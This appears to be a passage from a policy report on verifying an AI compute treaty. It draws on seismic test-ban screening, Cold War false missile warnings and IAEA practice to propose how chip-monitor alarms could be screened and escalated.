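An earthquake is a slip along a fault, often many kilometres down. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and has to be fairly close to the surface, because people can only place a bomb so deep. The screening tests use the resulting differences in seismic signals, with a margin for measurement error.

Fisk, Conrad and Jepsen, in *Development of Improved Capabilities for Depth Determination*, give the depth rule used at the prototype data centre. It screens out an event if

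D − (2s + k) > 10 km,

where D is the estimated depth, s is its standard error, and k is an extra safety margin, normally 20 km. An event with a standard error of 5 km must therefore appear to be deeper than 40 km. The limit of 10 km is itself cautious, since the deepest nuclear explosion took place at about 4 km.

The extra margin drops to zero when analysts find at least three clear echoes from the ground above the event, which fix its depth more precisely. In a sample of 5,412 events from late 1999, the depth rule screened out about 20%, but only 2% met the conditions for the zero margin. Fisk and colleagues compared the depths with those in an American catalogue and found that, with the full margin, the rule had not screened out any event that the catalogue placed shallower than 10 km. The zero margin was less safe, because analysts sometimes mistook another wave for an echo and a few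 of those events still met the conditions.

Another test compares two magnitudes, one from body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior (mb), and one from surface waves (Ms). When an earthquake and an explosion have the same body-wave magnitude, the earthquake usually has the larger surface waves. The current rule, as Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, give it, screens out an event if

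mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64,

where σ is the standard error of the difference. If an event's true difference were exactly 0.64, this rule would wrongly screen it out 2.5% of the time. Alvizuri and colleagues report how the data centre classified disturbances at three mines:

| Site | mb | Ms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron mine, northern Sweden, 2020 | 4.7 | 3.9 | Not screened out |
| Limestone mine, Tennessee, 2021 | 4.0 | Not measured | Insufficient data |
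| Apatite mine, north-west Russia, 2022 | 4.0 | 3.6 | Screened out |

All three were ordinary mining events. The program cleared only one of them, which was near the sites of two Soviet nuclear explosions from 1972 and 1984.

The margin of 1.96σ covers errors in measuring the two magnitudes but not an error in the rule itself. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* notes that the physics behind the rule is not fully understood. North Korea's first three nuclear tests had larger surface waves than other explosions with similar body waves, which made them look more like earthquakes than the older tests did.

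For events at sea, underwater microphones can distinguish an explosion in the water from an earthquake below the seabed. For events near a station, analysts can also compare P waves, which compress the rock, with S waves, which shear it. Explosions tend to produce relatively strong P waves and weak S waves. This comparison can help with events too small to produce measurable surface waves. The data centre calculates and stores the score but does not use it for screening, because member states' representatives decided that it might screen out an explosion. Villagrán and colleagues call such an error a false positive because the program is designed to detect earthquakes, but for someone looking for nuclear tests it would be a miss.

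### A long list and no accusations

Seismic screening keeps every event on the list until a screening test shows with confidence that it wasn't a nuclear explosion, so a missing measurement is never a reason to remove one. This makes sense if missing a nuclear test would do far more harm than listing an extra event in a bulletin. Kimpson's chip monitor, by contrast, flags departures from permitted work.

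In 2017 the program tested about 4,700 events that it could not screen out. The only known nuclear explosion that year was North Korea's sixth test, so about one in 4,700 of these events was a nuclear explosion. The equivalent figure in the Bayes example for chips was one in 30.

The CTBTO can tolerate this because it only flags events in its bulletin and accuses nobody. Analysts can dismiss many entries from the location alone. The data centre may not state whether an event was an earthquake, a chemical explosion or a nuclear test. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, recalls that the United States and other governments insisted on this rule during the negotiations. Each government decides for itself, and may add evidence from its own satellites and secret sensors. Most also seem to prefer to do their own screening. The data centre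 has 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin but only 15 to the screened one.

If the treaty enters into force, a government that suspects a test could request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The council must decide within 96 hours, and it can penalise a government that makes a frivolous or abusive request. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states it names have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia.

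### The Kara Sea earthquake

On 16 August 1997, eleven months after Russia signed the test ban treaty, an earthquake of about magnitude 3.5 occurred under the Kara Sea, east of the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Russia's nuclear test site is on those islands, and American satellites had recently photographed crews preparing equipment there. Russian officials said they were working on subcritical experiments, which involve no nuclear chain reaction and which the treaty allows. The best-placed seismic station, in northern Norway, was out of service after a power surge.

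The automatic software placed the event within a few tens of kilometres of the best later estimate. However, *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues, 1997) reports that the first analysis did not rule out a location on land and found signals similar to an explosion's. On 21 August Ringdal, who directed the Norwegian seismic centre NORSAR, faxed the Pentagon to say that the event was offshore and at least 100 km from the test site. A week later the *Washington Times* cited Pentagon officials who had "high confidence" that it was a nuclear test with a yield of 100 to 1,000 tons.

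Sykes traces part of the mistake to numbers that people took at face value. The newspaper treated a reported depth of zero as evidence against an earthquake, but analysts had set the depth to zero because they had too little data to calculate it. The bulletin also gave a magnitude of 3.9, based on two stations. A small event registers only at stations that receive unusually strong signals, so the average of their readings is too high. Sykes corrected the magnitude to 3.25, which would correspond to an explosion of only about 50 tons. A chip verifier could make the same mistake by estimating the size of a violation from only the sensors that flagged it.

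Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, thought the location alone ruled out a nuclear test, because nobody could plausibly have tested a bomb there, under about 400 metres of water, without a large drilling operation. They also found that the P waves were weak compared with the S waves, as in an earthquake. A smaller tremor, probably an aftershock, came from the same place four hours later. But Ringdal and colleagues considered the comparison of P and S waves inconclusive. They could find no surface waves, so neither the depth test nor the magnitude test could have screened out the event.

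The US government took until November to rule out a nuclear test. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that an expert panel for the CIA concluded the event was not nuclear but would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion.

Sykes suspects that the officials who leaked the story wanted to discredit the treaty, which President Clinton was about to send to the Senate. Whatever their motives, they gave too much weight to a coincidence. Crews often prepare equipment at a test site in summer, and small earthquakes happen near test sites everywhere. While the United States was preparing a subcritical experiment that year, a slightly larger earthquake struck its test site in Nevada. The Defense Department had also been wrong before, calling four of five small earthquakes around Novaya Zemlya since 1986 suspicious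 or ambiguous.

### Xenon from medical isotopes

Seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. The clearest evidence of a nuclear explosion is radioactive gas, especially xenon, which barely reacts with anything and can seep up through cracks in the rock. Some of the CTBTO's stations collect xenon from the air and measure its radioactive isotopes.

Factories that make medical isotopes release radioactive xenon, as nuclear tests do. Hospitals use technetium-99m for millions of scans a year, and manufacturers usually obtain its parent, molybdenum-99, by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then dissolving it, a process that releases the gas. A handful of these plants produce much of the world's background xenon, and nuclear power plants add smaller amounts. A monitoring station downwind may therefore detect xenon quite often without any nuclear test.

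Analysts can compare xenon-135, which has a half-life of about nine hours, with xenon-133, which has a half-life of about five days. Their ratio gives some indication of how the gas formed and how old it is. This becomes harder if the air takes a week to reach a station, because almost all the xenon-135 has decayed by then. Analysts also use weather models to trace the air back to possible sources.

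Some manufacturers have agreed to aim for a daily limit on their xenon emissions, and some share measurements from their chimneys so that analysts can subtract their plants' contribution. Both steps reduce false alarms without making the detectors less sensitive to a real test.

### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.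 China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the event occurred at 09:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded it, and Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

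The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Their positions work out to about 60 km from each other. The CTBTO can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that level. It wrote that, from its data alone, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with ...".

NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It found P waves that were strong relative to the S waves, which can indicate an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

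The magnitude 2.75 signal could have come from a hidden test or a mine blast, so it hardly changes the odds that a test took place. Richards and Kim estimate that a well-coupled explosion of magnitude 3 at the Russian site has a yield of about 50 tonnes, so magnitude 2.75 implies somewhat less. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If a test was hidden this way, its true yield could have been several hundred tonnes or more.

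Small events are also common in the region. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists only one event there for 21–23 June, of magnitude 3.87 and at a different time. Kitov, using a more sensitive method, found 30 in those three days, 20 of them between 6:00 and 15:00, and he attributes most to mines and other industry. If they had been spread evenly over the region, one would have fallen within 100 km of the test site about every two days. Most occurred in places already known for such activity, so the true rate near the site is probably lower. Even so, a small tremor near the site on a particular day is not strong evidence of a test.

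An inspection might help, but nobody can order one until the test ban treaty enters into force. The United States and China have been holding quiet talks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

### Three inspections or seven

Disagreement over unexplained tremors had already helped to defeat an earlier attempt at a complete test ban. In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of about 170 land stations. They estimated that the network would still be unable to tell 20 to 100 earthquakes a year from five-kiloton explosions. New data from American underground tests soon made the task seem harder.

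Inspectors could visit some of the unexplained events, but the governments couldn't agree on how many. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union, which offered three. By early 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union still offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and inspections also created opportunities for spying.

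The difference mattered statistically. Suppose there were 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union and inspectors chose among them at random.

| Secret tests among the 50 events | Chance of visiting at least one, three visits | Seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |

Better seismology could have closed the gap without either side conceding. If analysts had been able to explain all but 21 events, three visits would have given the same 14% chance of finding a single secret test. Instead, the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal.

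The quota of challenge inspections in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues is based on a similar judgement. The protection it provides will depend on how many sites still look suspicious after simpler checks.

### What carries over to chips

The CTBTO has an easier task than verifiers of a treaty on AI computing, because earthquakes do not change to avoid detection. Seismologists understand the main differences between earthquakes and explosions, and they have recordings of many past nuclear tests. They can also make new recordings from planned explosions. In September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). By comparison, Kimpson's reference for chip monitoring held less than a day of recordings.

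Screening could still help a chip verifier. In the Bayes example, only about 3% of flags are real. Suppose an automatic check wrongly clears 2.5% of the real flags. If it also clears half of the false ones, about the same fraction that seismic screening clears among events large enough to test, 6% of the remaining flags are real. If it clears 90% of the false ones, 24% of the remaining flags are real. But if an operator learns to make hidden training pass the check as often as honest work does, a check that clears 90% of the false flags also clears 90% of the real ones, and the share of real flags stays at 3%.

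Screening out an event on the strength of one favourable test would be dangerous for chips, because a cheat would only need to fool the weakest test. A verifier should either require several tests to agree or rely on tests that are very hard to fool. Depth is such a test for explosions, since a bomb-maker can't fake a depth of 40 km. The closest equivalent for chips may be exact re-computation combined with evidence that the declared work left no capacity for anything else. A power trace that looks like inference is much easier to fake.

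Parties to a compute treaty can agree to make permitted work easier to recognise, which they cannot do with earthquakes. After the Kara Sea event, Sykes similarly suggested that governments announce chemical explosions at their test sites, invite observers, and consider stopping subcritical experiments to avoid confusion. Operators of AI chips could use deterministic software, record every batch size, announce maintenance in advance and keep approved training in separate halls. Much of this would cost little, but it would reveal more about the operator's business. Daley warns that better analysis would make that problem worse, since it helps inspectors learn secrets as well as detect violations.

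The parties would also have to decide who judges the remaining flags. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a monitoring network partly modelled on the CTBTO's, but with automatic triggers for inspections. They argue that governments often fail to request an inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would avoid that problem, but they would require far better screening than the CTBTO has. If every event in its screened bulletin triggered an inspection, inspectors would have to start 67 inspections a day.

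## How false missile warnings were recognised

CTBTO analysts can take days to assess a suspicious tremor, but the officers who watched for nuclear missiles during the Cold War had only minutes to assess a warning. They too dealt with false warnings every day and never saw a real attack.

### Seven conferences a day

The American warning system used infrared satellites to spot the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars to track the missile. Most of the data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which passed its analysis to three other command posts. The satellites and some radars also sent data directly to all four posts.

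When a reading looked odd, the duty officers discussed it by telephone in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and some forces began to protect themselves. A missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, give the numbers for the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980:

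| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

There were about seven display conferences a day, with a possible threat about every four days. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up natural sources of heat. The system could tolerate this because the first step was only a telephone call between people already on duty.

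The number of serious cases is less certain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists five threat assessment conferences for the same period. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978), a White House memo, describes a seven-minute false alarm in June 1978 as the third such conference that year.

Two of the four conferences on the senators' list concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, was on the call. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that the radar warning was "high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the coast. The duty officer decided not to go further because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact passed.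 In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980). Faults in NORAD's computers caused the other two conferences.

### Test data on a live screen, 9 November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a simulated attack that had somehow entered the live system. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*.

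NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data straight from the sensors. Within a minute they saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. An officer at the Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

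By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had reason to reassure Carter.

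The doubts were slow to reach the people who would have advised Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a later account by Robert Gates, who went on to direct the CIA. According to Gates, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Odom called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

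After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. Newspapers, however, reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD moved its testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. *False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) records that before the site opened, the system again mistook a simulated target for a real one, this time during a test at a radar station not yet in service.

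A chip verifier faces the same danger, because it has to test its monitors regularly with known violations. The test results need a label that no later stage of processing can remove.

### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

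Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence for 3 June:

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | Bomber crews receive orders to board and start their engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
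| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | The bomber alert ends |

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and the posts' screens showed different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had all supposedly landed already. NORAD's screens, which got their data by another route, showed nothing unusual, and its staff could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else.

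Ending the incident still took half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But standing procedures also required precautions during a conference at that level, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

NORAD then installed software to catch the error if it recurred. The error recurred on 6 June, while staff were trying to reproduce it, but the software missed it. Bomber crews started their engines again, and that alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and later changed the format of the line-check message so that nobody could confuse it with an attack.

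Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater worried that the officers, who had handled the false data well, might have struggled if a real attack had followed while they were still looking for the fault. The problem continued after the repairs, and five years later Charles Bowsher, the head of the GAO, told Congress that "false events have not stopped" (Bowsher, 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

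### Five missiles, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

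No Soviet records comparable to Brown's memos are public, so the story depends mainly on what Petrov and a few others remembered. Petrov said he made his decision because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars did not confirm the launches. In some interviews he also mentioned a gut feeling and put the odds that the warning was real at about even. According to some accounts, he decided within about five minutes, but he could not be sure he was right until no missiles arrived.

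Accounts also differ on how much depended on Petrov. Popular versions credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The Russian government has maintained that no single officer could have started one, because a launch required confirmation from several sources. If Petrov had reported the warning as real, his report would have gone to leaders who already feared an attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that since 1981 the KGB's "main objective" had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.

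### One research rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object that resembled an American Trident missile rising from the Norwegian Sea. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on, reportedly for the first time in an emergency. He consulted his defence minister and senior commanders while the radars tracked the rocket. After about eight minutes, by most accounts, officers could tell it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. How seriously they had taken the threat is disputed.

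This was the only one of the four incidents in which the object existed and the sensor had measured it correctly, so a second radar would have confirmed the track. The officers lacked the launch notice. The closest equivalent for chips would be an operator's announcement of unusual but permitted work that never reached the people who read the monitors.

### What the number five told Petrov

Petrov's argument about the size of the attack was a judgement about whether a real strike or a false alarm was more likely to show so few missiles. Suppose that one real first strike in 1,000 would begin with about five missiles, while one false satellite warning in ten would show about five. Seeing five would then reduce the odds of an attack, relative to a false alarm, by a factor of 100. The lack of radar detections added little evidence of a false alarm at first, because missiles from America would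 not yet have risen above the radars' horizon.

The argument depended on knowing how the United States would attack. It would have given the wrong answer in November 1979, when the screens showed the massive attack that planners expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that officers were sceptical from the start because tension was low, and the sensor data then supported their doubts. In 1995 the argument would have been little reassurance, because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single missile exploding high above the country to blind its radars.

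Dismissing an alarm because it is small would be dangerous when looking for covert treaty violations. A first strike has to be large to destroy the other side's weapons, but a secret training run is easier to hide if it is small. If nine in ten hidden runs would use less than 1% of the fleet, and nine in ten false alarms also involve less than 1%, then an alarm's small size is not evidence for or against a violation. An inspector who dismissed an alarm because "nobody would cheat with only 1,000 chips" would be clearing an operator on the basis of something a careful cheat would also do.

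With chips, a verifier should usually be more doubtful of a very large alarm than of a small one. Suppose one hidden run in 100 would show up across the whole fleet at once, compared with one false alarm in ten. An alarm of that size would then multiply the odds of a fault, relative to a violation, by ten. The verifier would still have to check quickly, since an operator that had decided to break the treaty openly could use every chip it had.

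### When two sensors agree

The American system relied on satellites and radars together because they detect different things and should rarely be wrong at the same moment. Suppose each of two systems gives ten false warnings a year, at random times, and each warning lasts ten minutes. Two warnings overlap if the second system's begins less than ten minutes before or after the first's. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the expected number of overlaps a year is

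10 × 10 × (10 + 10) / 525,600 ≈ 0.0038,

or one in about 260 years. But if 1% of the warnings have a cause that triggers both systems, such as a fault in the computer that displays them, there will also be 0.1 shared warnings a year.

| Systems that must agree | False confirmations if independent | If 1% of warnings share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | One in 260 years | One in 10 years |
| Three | One in 900,000 years | One in 10 years |

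A third system makes almost no difference in the last column, because the shared fault triggers it too. Chance overlaps would be as common as shared faults only if no more than about one warning in 2,600 had a common cause. Ten warnings a year are too few to establish a share that small.

In 1979 and 1980 the false data entered the warning system after the sensors, so a separate route for the sensor readings protected the command posts. Similarly, a second current probe on a chip would offer little protection if the same program interpreted the readings from both probes.

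The standard of proof could also fall during a crisis. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single false reading from either satellites or radars could complete the pair. With the rates above, the chance of at least one false warning in a 30-day crisis is about 80% if one such reading is enough, and less than 1% if satellites and radars have to agree.

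Fear of a rival is a reason to start with a higher base rate, as Bayes' rule allows. It should not count as confirmation of a sensor reading, because it was there before the reading and would be there even if the reading were false. Sensor failures should not count as confirmation either, though Blair reported that NORAD was prepared to treat them as signs of attack in a crisis. A compute treaty may need to require an explanation for missing telemetry, but a broken sensor should not turn a weak flag into a confirmed violation.

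### Estimating the risk of accidental war

Several researchers have used the conference counts to estimate how often a false warning might start a nuclear war. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, assumed that in a serious crisis both superpowers would be ready to launch on warning, before any missile landed. They calculated from NORAD's data that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

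That result depends heavily on how long officers have to find the mistake. In Barrett and colleagues' later model, display conferences take about three and a half minutes on average to resolve, and the chance that one is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e<sup>−w/3.5</sup>. With their central estimates of the time available to a country that launches on warning, this gives:

| Apparent attack | Time to decide | Warnings still unresolved |
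|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile, aimed at Russia | Almost none | Nearly all |
| Submarine missile, aimed at the US | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Land-based missile, aimed at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Land-based missile, aimed at the US | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |

The other main inputs are 43 to 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year, and a crisis lasting 13 to 30 days that most likely occurs once in 50 years. The conference figures are American counts for 1977 to 1983. The model also applies them to Russia, where no comparable data are public. Odom's memo lists three threat assessments by June 1978, which suggests that even the American figures are too low for some years.

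The model's least certain input is the chance that leaders would launch after a serious false warning. Barrett and colleagues had one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which Yeltsin did not launch. They started by treating every probability as equally likely, then updated on that case, which gives an average chance of one in three. They had no cases of a serious false warning during a crisis, so the average for a crisis stays at one in two.

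*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by Barrett and colleagues, estimates the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war at 2% on average, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%, a 5,000-fold difference between its ends.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because officers would have more time to resolve a warning. Reducing false alarms helps less than one might expect, because in the model fewer past alarms also mean less evidence that people handle them safely.

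### What the averted crises prove

People recognised all four false warnings in time, but this is weak evidence that human judgement is reliable, because four successes out of four are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53%. In 1979 Brown concluded that the evidence for human judgement was strong, and told Carter that events had on the whole been reassuring. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same errors might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

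The absence of a nuclear war is also only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 2% a year from 1975 to 2012, the period Barrett and colleagues consider, the chance of avoiding war would still have been 46%. At 0.02% a year, it would have been 99%. Those 38 years therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Even that ratio may be too high, because a large enough war would have left few survivors to estimate the risk. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, also counts other routes to nuclear war and estimates that the expected probability over 66 years was above 50%.

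In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recommends studying the sequences of events that could lead to a catastrophe, because analysts can do this before one has happened. The many minor warnings are the best material for this. Four famous incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, but 147 possible threats in 18 months give some idea of how often officers had to rely on each safeguard.

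### Days instead of minutes

A chip verifier usually has far more time than missile warning crews had. A hidden run on 3,000 chips, for example, would take four days. If alarms take a day to resolve on average, and the times follow the distribution in Barrett and colleagues' model, 2% will still be unresolved after four days. If they take two days on average, 14% will be. The verifier therefore loses little by waiting a few hours for a second sensor or a re-computation, whereas a wait that long in 1980 would have left the bombers no chance to escape.

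An operator that used the whole fleet, however, could finish in under an hour. No investigation would be fast enough to stop that, so the verifier could only collect evidence after the violation was complete.

Allowing more time for confirmation also makes accidental agreement more common. The two systems in the earlier example would raise flags within ten minutes of each other by chance about once in 260 years, but within a day of each other about once every two years. With two such systems on each of 300,000 chips, even the ten-minute rule would produce about three false confirmations a day. Confirmation should therefore require both systems to flag the same chips during the same minutes, even if the verifier takes days to compare the flags. Across a whole fleet, such confirmation still won't be enough for an accusation.

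Missile officers who dismissed a real attack would have found out within half an hour, but a chip inspector who dismisses a real violation as a software fault may never find out. The case will be recorded as another false alarm, so the verifier's statistics would overstate both the monitors' false-alarm rate and the inspectors' accuracy. One remedy is to have a second team reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed alarms. If ten of 1,000 dismissed alarms were real, a thorough review of 200 would have an almost 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

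## Responding in steps, from a flag to an accusation

Since a chip verifier usually has days to check an alarm, it can take several steps between the first flag and a formal accusation. If each step takes more effort and uses better evidence than the last, the verifier will resolve most false alarms privately and with little effort.

The IAEA already works in roughly this way. Before it draws a conclusion about a country, it must address any anomalies, questions or inconsistencies it has found and judge whether any sign of a safeguards concern remains, according to its *Drawing safeguards conclusions*. Its glossary has a separate term, "non-compliance", for a state's violation of its obligations (IAEA usage since at least 2022). *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, an American laboratory report, notes that anomalies normally have innocent causes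 and that follow-up is meant to find the ones that matter.

However, an innocent explanation for one anomaly does not clear a country of other violations. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said the traces had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and in September 2005 the IAEA reported that its samples tended to support this for most of them. That same month its Board of Governors still found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had hidden other nuclear work for years.

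### Five steps for chips

Cankaya called for such a procedure for chips but left open what an investigation would involve, since that is partly a political question. The steps and deadlines below are one example.

| Step | Trigger | Who learns of it | Deadline | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retest | A flag | Nobody, though software logs it | 1 hour | A different instrument confirms the declared work |
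| Operator's explanation | A failed retest, which counts as an alarm | The operator and the verifier's duty staff | 1 day | Records that the verifier can check, such as a repair log |
| Joint technical review | No explanation, or one that the records contradict | Engineers from both sides | 3 days | The engineers reproduce the fault or re-compute the work |
| Request for access | A review that finds no agreed cause | Both governments | 5 days | Inspectors examine the chips and find nothing prohibited |
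| Allegation | Evidence of a violation, or a refusal of access | All parties to the treaty | Set by the treaty | A decision by the treaty's council |

A missed deadline should move the case up a step automatically, or an operator could stall indefinitely. Even so, the first four steps can take just over nine days, and 3,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in four days. The operator should therefore have to preserve its records and leave the flagged chips in place from the moment of the alarm.

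The treaty could also require the operator to pause flagged chips. With three single-chip alarms a day and each pause lasting a day, only about three chips in 300,000 would be idle at any time. Pausing a whole network cluster would idle far more chips, so the treaty should require stronger evidence for that step.

Some failures should skip the early steps. In Cankaya's design, the verifier asks for the original data behind a random sample of its stored traffic fingerprints. An operator that cannot produce data matching a fingerprint has failed outright, and a retest would add nothing. If the data match but recomputing the work gives a different answer, the operator's records may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the work may not be what the operator claimed. If the two sides' computers disagree with each other, no result leaves the building and engineers have to find out which computer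 is wrong.

Daley describes a jointly run technical secretariat that would request "managed access", a visit with limits that protect the operator's secrets. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Governments would hear of a case only at this step, which would lower the risk of a leak like the one after the Kara Sea earthquake.

### From 300 flags a day to three cases a year

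Suppose the monitor produces 300 false flags a day across the example fleet, as before. Suppose also that the retest clears 99% of them, the operator's explanation clears 95% of the rest, and the joint review clears 95% of the remainder. A real violation, treated as a single case, has a 90% chance of staying flagged at each step.

| Stage | False cases remaining | Chance that a violation is still under investigation |
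|---|---|---|
| Before the retest | 300 a day | 100% |
| After the retest | 3 a day | 90% |
| After the explanation | 55 a year | 81% |
| After the review | 2.7 a year | 73% |

These percentages are assumptions, since nobody has tried the procedure. If they are right, three fairly ordinary checks could reduce about 110,000 flags a year to about three requests for access, while wrongly clearing 27% of violations. If a violation lasted long enough to produce two independent cases, the chance of wrongly clearing both would be about 7%. The real chance is probably higher, because an operator is likely to reuse an excuse that has worked.

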